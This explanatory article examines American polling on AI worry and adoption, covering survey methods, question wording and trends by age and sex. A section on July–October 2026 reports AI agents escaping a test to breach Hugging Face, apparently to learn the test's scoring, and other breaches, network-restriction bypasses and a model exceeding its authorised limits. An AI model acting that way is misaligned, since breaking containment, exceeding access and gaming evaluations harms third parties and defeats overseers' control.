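# American attitudes to AI safety and AI adoption, compared with other countries

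## The surveys, their terms and the events of 2026

Americans use artificial intelligence (AI) more each year and like it less. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, reports that about half of US adults now use chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language, and roughly a quarter use one every day. When Pew asked US adults in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). By contrast, excitement and nervousness are nearly equal across the 32 countries in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

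Part of the American contrast comes from how people read polls. Pollsters ask separately whether people use AI, expect to benefit from it, worry about it, and want companies or governments to slow or regulate it. Headline writers often merge these questions, although the same person can answer yes to all four.

Dana, an invented survey respondent, is a 34-year-old bookkeeper who, like half of adults, uses a chatbot. It drafts her letters to clients most mornings, and because this saves her time, she says AI is good for her personally. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that half of the adults in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll said the same. Dana also expects her firm to stop hiring trainees, and she tells Pew she is "more concerned than excited". She doubts that anyone checks new systems properly before companies release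 them, so she agrees with the 64% of adults who think AI is developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Her four answers are consistent, but a reporter would take her for an enthusiast from the first two alone, or for an opponent from the last two.

Real respondents can be much like her. The Los Angeles Times story quotes Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to create assignments, is deeply concerned about what it does to children, and is frustrated that the president opposes regulating it. Such people can't be rare. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about half of adults used chatbots and about two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least roughly one adult in six must belong to both groups, and the true overlap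 is probably much larger.

Adoption means the use of AI products by people or organisations. Surveys measure it by what respondents say they do, which is slightly imprecise because people don't always know when they are using AI. A tenth of adults told Pew that they weren't sure whether they had read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. The concerned-or-excited question is Pew's standard measure of worry. As worded in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), it asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes a person feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A forced choice is a question without a middle answer like "equally both". Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, so Dana might hold all four of her views firmly and still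 base her vote on rent.

### Who runs the surveys and whom they ask

Pew surveys a probability panel, a standing group of respondents it recruits at random so that nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of an invitation. It draws household addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, mails each household a letter with a small payment, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. Most members answer online, and a few by telephone. The February survey included 5,119 adults and the June survey 3,488.

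Pew invites people at random, but those who accept are not necessarily a random sample. Gottfried and colleagues report the response at each stage: 12% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active by February 2026, and 87% of the members sampled for that month's survey completed it. The cumulative response rate is therefore 3%. Pew corrects for the missing 97% by weighting, which gives more weight to the answers of under-represented groups so that the sample matches the population. The weights cover age, education, race, party, 2024 vote and, importantly for a survey about AI, how often people use the internet, among other things. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. If people who distrust technology companies are also less likely to accept survey invitations, whatever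 their age, party or internet habits, Pew's figures would understate distrust.

The Bentley-Gallup survey is a yearly study of how Americans see business, run by the polling company Gallup with Bentley University in Massachusetts. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults for it between May 4 and 11. The survey uses a panel that Gallup selects through random phone calls and addresses, according to Bentley University's *Public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low*, which describes an earlier wave. Its main question on AI is whether AI does more harm or good in society at large. In 2026, 39% of adults said it does more harm than good, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

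Interviewers for Quinnipiac University in Connecticut call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, reaching a fresh sample for each poll instead of using a panel. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they reached 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23. The poll is useful beside Pew's because it asks about excitement and concern in separate questions. It found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both.

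Most of the frequent polls come from two news agencies. The Associated Press works with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and their joint centre polls members of AmeriSpeak, NORC's standing panel. AP-NORC (2026) weights the answers to census data and the 2024 presidential result. Reuters works with the polling company Ipsos, which has asked Americans about AI's effect on society several times since March. The Straits Times reported the September round, an online poll of 1,277 adults, in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

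The Ipsos AI Monitor, now in its fifth year, is the main source for comparing countries. Ipsos asks people in 32 countries the same questions about excitement and nervousness, and it too finds that people often feel both. Its New Zealand edition, Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), reports that, on average across those countries, people under 35 are the most likely to be excited about AI (56%) and also the most likely to be nervous about it (52%).

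Many other polls rely on an opt-in panel, a group of online volunteers whom the pollster weights so that the sample resembles the population. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2025), for example, recruits registered voters through several commercial web panels, then weights them by about ten characteristics and by their propensity to be online. This method is cheap and fast, but nobody knows what chance any given American had of being sampled, and people who sign up for online surveys may well be unusually comfortable with software.

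Nearly every poll comes with a margin of error, the range within which a result would fall 95 times in 100 if only chance in sampling mattered. For a simple random sample of *n* people, and an answer that about half of them give, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of *n*. For Quinnipiac University's 1,397 adults, that is 2.6 points. Quinnipiac states 3.3 because it adds an allowance for the precision that a real sample loses compared with a simple random one, for instance through weighting. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll states 1.99 points for 2,413 voters, almost exactly what the formula gives. Its margin therefore seems to include no allowance for weighting. It is also calculated as if the poll's volunteers had been chosen at random, so a smaller margin does not indicate a better poll.

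The margin of error is smaller for lopsided answers and larger for small groups. Bentley University gave 2.1 points for results near 50% and 1.3 for results near 10% or 90%, so the margin on Pew's 9% is smaller than the 1.8 points Pew quotes for its full June sample. Pew's February survey included 723 adults under 30, with a margin of 4.3 points for that group, and many stories about young people and AI rely on samples of about that size or smaller. The margin doesn't account for the effect of wording, and results can differ by far more than three points when pollsters ask about the same technology in different terms.

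### What happened between July and October 2026

The polls of late 2026 followed several months of unusual news. Much of it added to the public debate about AI safety, which is about whether advanced AI could cause serious harm, through misuse or by escaping human control, and what to do about it.

The events began with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that the agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that at first neither company knew. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13 and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were the likely attackers to July 20. *Brief independent investigation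 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic had a similar problem. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. By October, the targets of AI agents included private companies, research institutions and several government agencies, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

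The Straits Times reports that early in September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI might wipe out humanity, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

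By September 25, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press tied the pause to incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026), while Press Trust of India pointed to an agent that bypassed network restrictions on September 20 (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Three days after the pause became public, news emerged that OpenAI would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). At the end of the month, President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology executives at the White House, and the companies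 signed a voluntary accord on reviewing their own systems.

These dates limit what each poll can show. The March Quinnipiac poll, the Bentley-Gallup survey in May and Pew's June survey all came before the Hugging Face attack. Two polls began within a week of Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes one, which CBS News and the polling company YouGov conducted on September 16–18. The other was the Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on September 20. Respondents to both could have heard of the attack, the resignation and the essay, but not of the pause. According to Pointer, AP-NORC interviewed people from September 24 to 28, so the pause became public partway through the interviews and the shelved release only on the last day.

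There is little evidence that the news caused any difference between the earlier and later polls. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of adults who saw AI as having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. The margin of error is about three points for each figure and about four for the change between them, so chance alone could produce the rise. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% when Quinnipiac asked the same question in March.

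The change may have been so small because much of the worry was already there. In Pew's survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, and they answered in the last full week of June, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Inattention is a less obvious explanation, since 69% of adults in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, though people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news.

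## How worried Americans are, and how the question changes the answer

Most of the worry Pew measured in June 2026 was already there by the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results for all six times Pew has asked US adults its concerned-or-excited question. The rows don't always add up to 100% because a few people skipped the question each time.

| Interview dates | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
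|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The one large change came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the concerned share rose by 14 points, while the middle group shrank by ten points and the excited group by five. Since then the concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52%. McClain and Park write that Americans have become "increasingly worried" over the years, which is true if the comparison starts in 2021 but could easily be misread as a rise every year.

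Changes in Pew's method can't explain the jump. The question's wording was identical in 2022 and 2023. The 2021 version had opened with a short explanation of what AI programs do, but the concerned share moved by only one point when Pew dropped the explanation. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were also both entirely online, since Pew didn't add telephone interviews until June 2024. The arrival of ChatGPT is a plausible cause, because OpenAI launched it a few weeks before the December 2022 survey, but a series of polls can't establish that.

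The latest change, from 50% to 52%, is much harder to interpret. Pew Research Center (2025) gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the 5,023 adults it interviewed in June 2025, and the margin for June 2026 was 1.8. To get the margin for the difference between two separate samples, one squares the two margins, adds them and takes the square root:

√(1.6² + 1.8²) = √5.8 ≈ 2.4 points

The two-point change is smaller than its 2.4-point margin of error, so chance could account for it. If opinion hadn't moved at all, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Pew publishes whole numbers, so the unrounded change could be anything from one point to three. The true margin for the change is probably a bit below 2.4, because some of the same panel members probably answered in both years and a person's answers tend to resemble each other. Worry in 2026 was probably about where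 it had been for three years.

The total has held steady, but concern has changed within some age groups. Adults under 30 have become more worried, while the share of 50- to 64-year-olds who are concerned fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

### A second series with a dip in the middle

The trend was different in Gallup's yearly survey for Bentley University. In 2023, 40% of adults thought AI did more harm than good. That share fell to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025, when 57% chose "equal amounts" of harm and good, up from 50% in 2023, according to Gallup (2025). In 2026, the "more harm" share rose to 39%.

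That rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The full 2025 report (Gallup, 2025) gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for results near 50%. If the 2026 margin was similar, the margin for the difference between the two years is about four points, half the size of the change. Gallup describes 2026 as the end of two years of improving attitudes, but on the harm question, all of the improvement came in the first of those years. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose in both years, from 21% to 23% to 31%, then fell to 27% in 2026.

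Pew and Gallup both found little overall change in opinion between 2023 and 2026. Pew had 52% concerned in both years, and Gallup had 40% and then 39% seeing more harm than good. In the two years in between, however, Gallup's figure fell by nine points and Pew's by only two. Both organisations recruit their panels at random and interview mostly or entirely online, so the most likely cause is the difference in their questions. Pew asks how people feel about meeting more AI in daily life, while Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good. Someone who used to think AI did more harm than good could have decided by 2025 that it did about as much of each, and still have been uneasy about its growing use. That person would have left Gallup's negative group but stayed in Pew's.

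Other polls that asked whether AI is good or bad support this reading. Quinnipiac found that 55% of adults in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports this rise of 11 percentage points as 11%. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether AI "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. The share answering "bad" fell from 34% in June 2023 to 28% in July 2025, then rose to 40% that December. Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that opinion became more negative between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and Napolitan found the same in the second half of 2025. Only the Gallup and Napolitan series go back to 2023, and in both the negative share fell before it rose.

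Pew's question may also be less sensitive to a recent rise in concern, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is alarmed now would give the same answer both times. Pew and Gallup ask nearly the same question about jobs, and between 2024 and 2026 the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% in Pew's surveys and from 75% to 79% in Gallup's.

Gallup's and Pew's results by age partly agree. Gallup attributes the improvement in attitudes up to 2025 to adults over 30, and Pew's concerned share also fell over those two years among people aged 50 to 64 (from 59% to 52%) and those 65 and over (from 61% to 56%). Rising worry among younger adults offset much of that decline in Pew's total. The two pollsters disagree for 2026, when Gallup found that negative views had grown in every age group, while Pew found that concern had fallen among people aged 50 to 64.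 The Pew result comes from one age group in one survey, so it is weak evidence.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,241 people who answered in February or March and again in June or July. The share of the full sample expecting AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. The survey could evidently detect a change, since opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

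The overall result in the Annenberg survey held steady between spring and summer, but individual answers changed a good deal. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers on AI's expected impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in how people ranked against each other and 0 no relation. The spring answers therefore account for about two-fifths of the variation in the summer ones (0.64 squared is about 0.41). Some people will have changed their minds. Others probably sit close to the line between "equal" and "somewhat negative" and choose differently from day to day. When many people are that close to the line, a small change in the question can move a lot of them across it.

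### Five questions about the same mood

Between May and October 2026, four polling organisations asked Americans for an overall view of AI in five polls, two of them by Ipsos. The share answering negatively ranged from 39% to 57%.

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | What it asked | Negative | Positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup, from Gallup | May 4–11 | 3,270 adults, random panel | "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?" (do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts) | 39% | 9% | 52% equal amounts |
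| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 adults, random panel | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel (more concerned, more excited, or equally both) | 52% | 9% | 37% equally both |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to September 20 | 1,277 adults, online | Whether AI is having a negative or a positive impact on society | 39% | 11% | About 50% |
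| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30 | Adults, random phone calls | Whether AI will do more harm than good, or more good than harm, in people's day-to-day lives | 53% | 34% | 13% no opinion |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults, random panel | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | About 1% |

In the Reuters/Ipsos row, most of the half of adults who answered neither "negative" nor "positive" probably saw AI's impact as mixed. The Straits Times reported that they were all unsure or gave no answer, which would be odd in a poll where 69% had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports that a majority of Americans see AI's impact on society today as mixed, with 35% negative and 10% positive. Those figures are so close to the Reuters ones that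 they probably come from the same question.

### What a middle answer does

Comparing the two Ipsos polls shows the effect of a middle answer most clearly. They asked similar questions about three weeks apart, yet 39% of respondents were negative in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll and 57% in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. The October poll drew its sample from KnowledgePanel, Ipsos's randomly recruited panel. This comparison assumes the September poll did too, as the June Reuters round did (Ipsos, 2026).

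The positive share rose even more, from 11% to 42%. Without a middle answer, the half of adults who had been in neither camp apparently split into about 18 points for "bad" and 31 for "good", so more than six in ten of them leaned towards "good" when they had to choose. Comparing the October poll with Bentley-Gallup's gives almost the same split, 18 points and 33. These splits are inferred from different samples and slightly different wording, since nobody put both versions of the question to the same people. But they suggest that Americans with mixed feelings about AI are, if anything, mildly favourable to it.

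The word "mildly" matters here, because in October only 2% thought AI "extremely" good for society, while 17% thought it extremely bad. A writer could accurately cite Ipsos polls from that autumn to stress hostility, since barely one American in ten saw AI as a positive force, or to play it down, since four in ten called AI good for society.

Results also vary among polls that force a choice. Marquette Law School found that voters nationwide called the development of AI a bad thing for society by 65% to 35%, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. That is eight points more negative than the October result. Marquette reported on voters and ABC on all adults, and their questions differed, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause.

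Pew's question looks like an exception, because it offers a middle answer and 52% still choose the negative one. That answer is probably easier to choose because a person can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think it does more good than harm. Calling AI harmful on balance is a stronger claim, and fewer people make it when they can say "equal amounts" instead.

### Not sure, not asked, or not offered

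The share of people who answer "not sure" depends on how a poll is conducted, and a larger share leaves fewer people in every other category. In Quinnipiac's September telephone poll, 13% of respondents offered no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or good. In Pew's mostly online June survey, which asked how people felt about AI, those with no opinion had to skip the question, and 1% did. Americans are unlikely to have been that much surer of their feelings in June than of their expectations in September, so the difference in method probably explains at least part of the gap.

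The share who are unsure also depends on how much information people have about the subject. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, which includes "not sure" answers in its totals, 9% were unsure in the spring about AI's overall impact on the country and 10% about its impact on medical research, compared with 26% for household utility costs and 30% for competition with China. On subjects like the last two, a poll that reports only positive and negative answers leaves out the most common response or one nearly as common.

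People who never use AI were unsure more often than heavy users (15% against 5% in the summer wave), and those who did answer were more negative. Dropping unsure respondents from a table therefore gives slightly more weight to people who know the technology.

### Society, daily life and oneself

Americans rate AI more negatively when asked about its effect on society than when asked about its effect on themselves. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them. The same people answered both questions in one interview, so differences in sample or date can't explain the gap.

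The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a larger gap, but only for risks. In October 2025, 48.6% of Americans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but just 24.1% thought it was that risky for themselves. About the same share expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society (25.5%) as for themselves (25.3%). So people seem to expect the same modest benefits for themselves as for society, but expect most of the harm to fall on others. That might be ordinary optimism about their own lives, or it might be reasonable, since someone with a secure job and no children can think AI threatens jobs and children without expecting to be hurt.

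The University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC, found a similar pattern in 2025. Its *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that about two in five adults thought AI would do more to hurt than help society, while opinion about its effect on them personally was more divided.

This difference can shrink when pollsters ask about the future. When Pew asked in February 2026 about the next 20 years, more respondents expected AI's impact to be negative than positive, both for society and for themselves (Pew Research Center, *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026). People who are content with what AI does for them now may still expect to lose from it later. Quinnipiac also asked about the future, specifically what AI *will* do in people's day-to-day lives, and its 53% falls midway between the ABC figures for society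 and for people personally.

### Agreeing, adding up and going first

People who have no firm view tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, partly from politeness and partly because agreeing takes less thought than objecting. Researchers call this acquiescence. It inflates support for a claim and for its opposite, so a poll that asks "do you agree that…" can overstate support for whichever position its statements express.

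When the Wisconsin survey used this format, 61.2% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that they supported research involving AI. About a quarter expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society. Acquiescence explains at most part of that gap, since people can support research without expecting AI to benefit society. Another part comes from how the university grouped the answers, because "at least somewhat" includes lukewarm people and "very or extremely" leaves them out. Different cutoffs can distort comparisons between polls in the same way.

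All five questions in the table let people choose between a negative and a positive answer, rather than agree or disagree with a statement. This is the usual remedy for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, so acquiescence can't explain why the results differ.

The order of the answers can also matter. People reading a list on a screen tend to favour the options near the top, while people listening on the phone tend to favour the last ones they heard. Pew therefore shows "more excited" first to some respondents and "more concerned" first to others, but always puts "equally" last. AP-NORC (2025) reversed the answers for half of its sample in one poll. Varying the order makes these effects roughly cancel out across the sample, though individuals can still be swayed. Pew's rotation doesn't balance any effect of always putting "equally" last.

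Question order can also affect responses, and rotating the answers doesn't prevent that. If pollsters ask about job losses, hacking and extinction before asking how people feel about AI, they have reminded people of three reasons to worry. Pew's published results for June 2026 list the question about feelings before the one about jobs, so if Pew asked them in that order, the jobs question can't have influenced the answers about feelings.

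### The panel and the sponsor

If the volunteers on opt-in panels are unusually comfortable with software, those panels should produce rosier views of AI. Pollsters try to correct for this, for example in a national survey by UMass Lowell (2025), for which YouGov interviewed 1,165 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched a target sample drawn from census data. YouGov matched them on gender, age, race and education, then weighted the sample by region and home ownership, among other things, but none of those characteristics measures how people feel about software.

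The size of this effect for AI is uncertain. To measure it, a pollster would have to ask both kinds of panel the same question in the same week. But it doesn't explain the differences among the five polls in the table, because four of them chose people at random and the fifth, from Reuters, probably did too. Since their sampling was broadly similar, the 18-point spread must come mostly from what they asked. Sampling error seems to be one of the smaller causes of differences between AI polls. Ipsos (2026), in the method note for its April poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, warns that it is not the only cause of differences between polls.

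Sponsors decide which subjects a survey covers, how it frames them and which results to publicise. Google, which sells AI products, paid for *Our Life With AI*, a survey for which Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries. Ipsos also carried out the gloomy Reuters and ABC polls, so readers can learn little from the polling company's name about who chose the questions. Non-commercial interests can also shape a survey. EPIC, which studies energy and the environment, headlined its report with the finding that Americans worry more about AI's environmental impact than about other threats, a ranking that depends on which threats the survey listed.

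Sponsored results can still be accurate. Ipsos has its own reputation to protect, and a question that Google paid for can be fair. Readers can look for the full questionnaire and check whether the sponsor has released all of the answers. Sponsored findings are most persuasive when they go against the sponsor's interest, or when an independent pollster gets the same result with different wording.

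### What holds under every wording

In all five polls in the table, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. The gap is 43 points in Pew's survey, 30 in Bentley-Gallup's, 28 in the Reuters poll, 19 in Quinnipiac's and 15 in ABC's. The Annenberg survey, which offered five answers and a "not sure" option, had 39% negative and 18% positive in the summer. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question, but negative answers lead in all of these polls despite their different middle answers, time spans and interview methods.

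People with strong views are also mostly negative. The October poll was the most lopsided, with 17% answering "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". In the Annenberg survey, 21% expected a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one. Many people also choose a middle answer whenever pollsters offer one, including 35% in the Annenberg survey, 37% in Pew's and 52% in Bentley-Gallup's.

The claim that *most* Americans see AI negatively is weaker. Pew, Quinnipiac and ABC found a negative majority, but Bentley-Gallup and Reuters did not. Quinnipiac's 53% in September is also within the margin of error of 50%, if that margin was close to the 3.3 points in its March poll. Nor is there good evidence that worry has risen steadily, since the two series that go back to 2023 were both at about the same level in 2026.

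Some surveys from 2025 had more positive than negative answers. The University of South Carolina found that half of US adults saw AI's overall impact as positive and 28% as negative, up from 22%. In July 2025 the Napolitan News Service found that 48% of voters considered programs like ChatGPT good for America and 28% considered them bad, but by December the two sides were level. Both surveys came before the 2026 polls in the table, and the Napolitan question names a product that many respondents use, which probably makes them think of a helpful chatbot more than a data centre or a lost job. The negative lead therefore applies to AI in general in 2026, but not to every AI product or to people's own dealings with AI, on which the October poll found Americans almost equally divided.

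## Why Americans use AI more while liking it less

In February 2026, 49% of US adults told Pew that they use chatbots, and about a quarter said they use one every day. When Pew last asked, in August 2024, 33% had used one. Between the two surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. People who had tried ChatGPT once and given up counted as users under the old wording, but many of them probably don't under the new one, so the true increase may be larger than 16 points.

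ChatGPT use has grown fastest in the past two years. The share of adults who had used it rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2025 and 44% in 2026, with the same change of wording. Google's Gemini is second at 24%. The most common use of chatbots is searching for information, which 42% of adults do. Among employed adults, 38% use them for tasks at work. A quarter of all adults use them for fun, a fifth for medical advice, and a tenth for emotional support.

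Telephone polls by Quinnipiac University show the same pattern. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%. These are net changes, and individuals may have moved in any direction, but much of the rise in pessimism seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion.

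AI use hasn't grown steadily in every group. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that adults aged 30 to 44 used AI less in November 2025 than in August, both at work and at home. NORC interviewed only 1,121 adults of all ages in the August round, so a small dip in one age group could be due to chance.

### Personal and social judgements

In Pew's February survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots made them more productive, and 9% said less productive. Among all adults, including the half who never use a chatbot, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Most users (58%) also felt better informed. But 74% of users said chatbots made no difference to their happiness, and slightly more thought chatbots hurt their relationships (15%) than helped them (13%).

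Pew also asked adults how AI would affect society and themselves over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. The nine-point gap between the negative shares is close to the eight-point gap (57% against 49%) that The Pulse of NH reported from the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, although Pew asked about the future and offered a middle answer.

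Voters gave Fox News similar answers in November 2025, when 50% said AI was good in day-to-day life and 37% said it was good for society. In April 2026, Fox asked whether AI helps or hurts. "Hurts" led by 5 points on people's daily lives, 15 on the national economy and 35 on US job creation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). But it led by 50 points on privacy, which is a personal matter, so people do see some of AI's harms as affecting themselves.

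In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025, 48.6% of adults said AI was very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% said so for the average American, and 24.1% for themselves. The question about the average American helps to explain the gap between the other two answers. If people judged their own risk as they judge other people's, the figures for the average American and for themselves should be close. The 11-point difference suggests that many people think they will fare better than others. The further 14 points between the average American and society may reflect harms that don't fall on people one at a time, such as damage to elections or to trust in what people see online.

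### Young adults

Young adults use chatbots the most but have grown more worried about AI, so using AI does not seem to be enough to make people like it. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, after a dip to 39% in 2024. The excited share fell from 17% to 11%. Among people 65 and over, concern hardly changed (61% to 59%), so the gap between the youngest and oldest adults shrank from 19 points to four.

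Pew's under-30 group in 2026 included people aged 18 to 20, who had been too young for the 2023 survey. They make up about a quarter of the group's 12 birth years. If concern among the rest had stayed at 42%, about 94% of these newcomers would have had to be concerned to bring the group up to 55% (0.75 × 42 + 0.25 × 94 = 55). That is very unlikely, so a good many young adults must have changed their minds.

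Young Americans are now the most negative age group on some questions about AI, but not all. In Pew's February survey, 48% of under-30s expected AI's effect on society to be negative, compared with 35% of people 65 and over. In the October poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. But people 65 and over are still slightly more negative when Pew asks whether they are concerned or excited about AI. Quinnipiac found no notable age gap, with 55% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 to 2008) expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life, the same as adults overall.

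Some of the age difference comes from older people being unsure. In Pew's February survey, 21% of those 65 and over didn't know what AI would do to society, compared with 8% of under-30s. Leaving out the people who were unsure, about 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest were negative, which narrows the gap from 13 points to eight.

### Women, men and people who stay away

Women have almost caught up with men in using chatbots. Men led by 11 points in 2024 but by only 3 points in February 2026 (50% against 47%), although they were still more likely to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%). Women remain much more pessimistic than men about how AI will affect them. Among women, 33% expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one, while men were about evenly split, with 27% negative and 29% positive.

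Women may get less out of the tools, since 25% of them said chatbots helped their productivity, compared with 35% of men. They may also have more to lose at work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 39% of employed women and 23% of employed men worried that AI could make their jobs obsolete. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation. Men are more likely to have heard a lot about AI, but Gottfried and colleagues point out that women are also more negative than men in surveys of AI experts, who know the subject well.

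About half of adults don't use chatbots. When Pew asked these non-users why, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worry about their personal information, and 45% distrust of the answers. And 29% said they didn't know how to use chatbots. Only 3% gave fear of being judged as a major reason, so there's little sign that social disapproval is reducing use.

Two-thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 20% said they were at least somewhat likely to. If all of that 20% started and no current users stopped, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to about 59%. People are poor at predicting their own habits, but these answers suggest that adoption could slow well before it is universal.

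### The public and the experts

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), Pew surveyed about 1,000 experts living in the United States, whom it found mainly through AI conference programmes. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public.

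Both groups answered in the second half of 2024, so the study can't show what experts thought after the incidents of 2026. In February 2026, 16% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on society, which suggests that the public's view has barely changed since the study.

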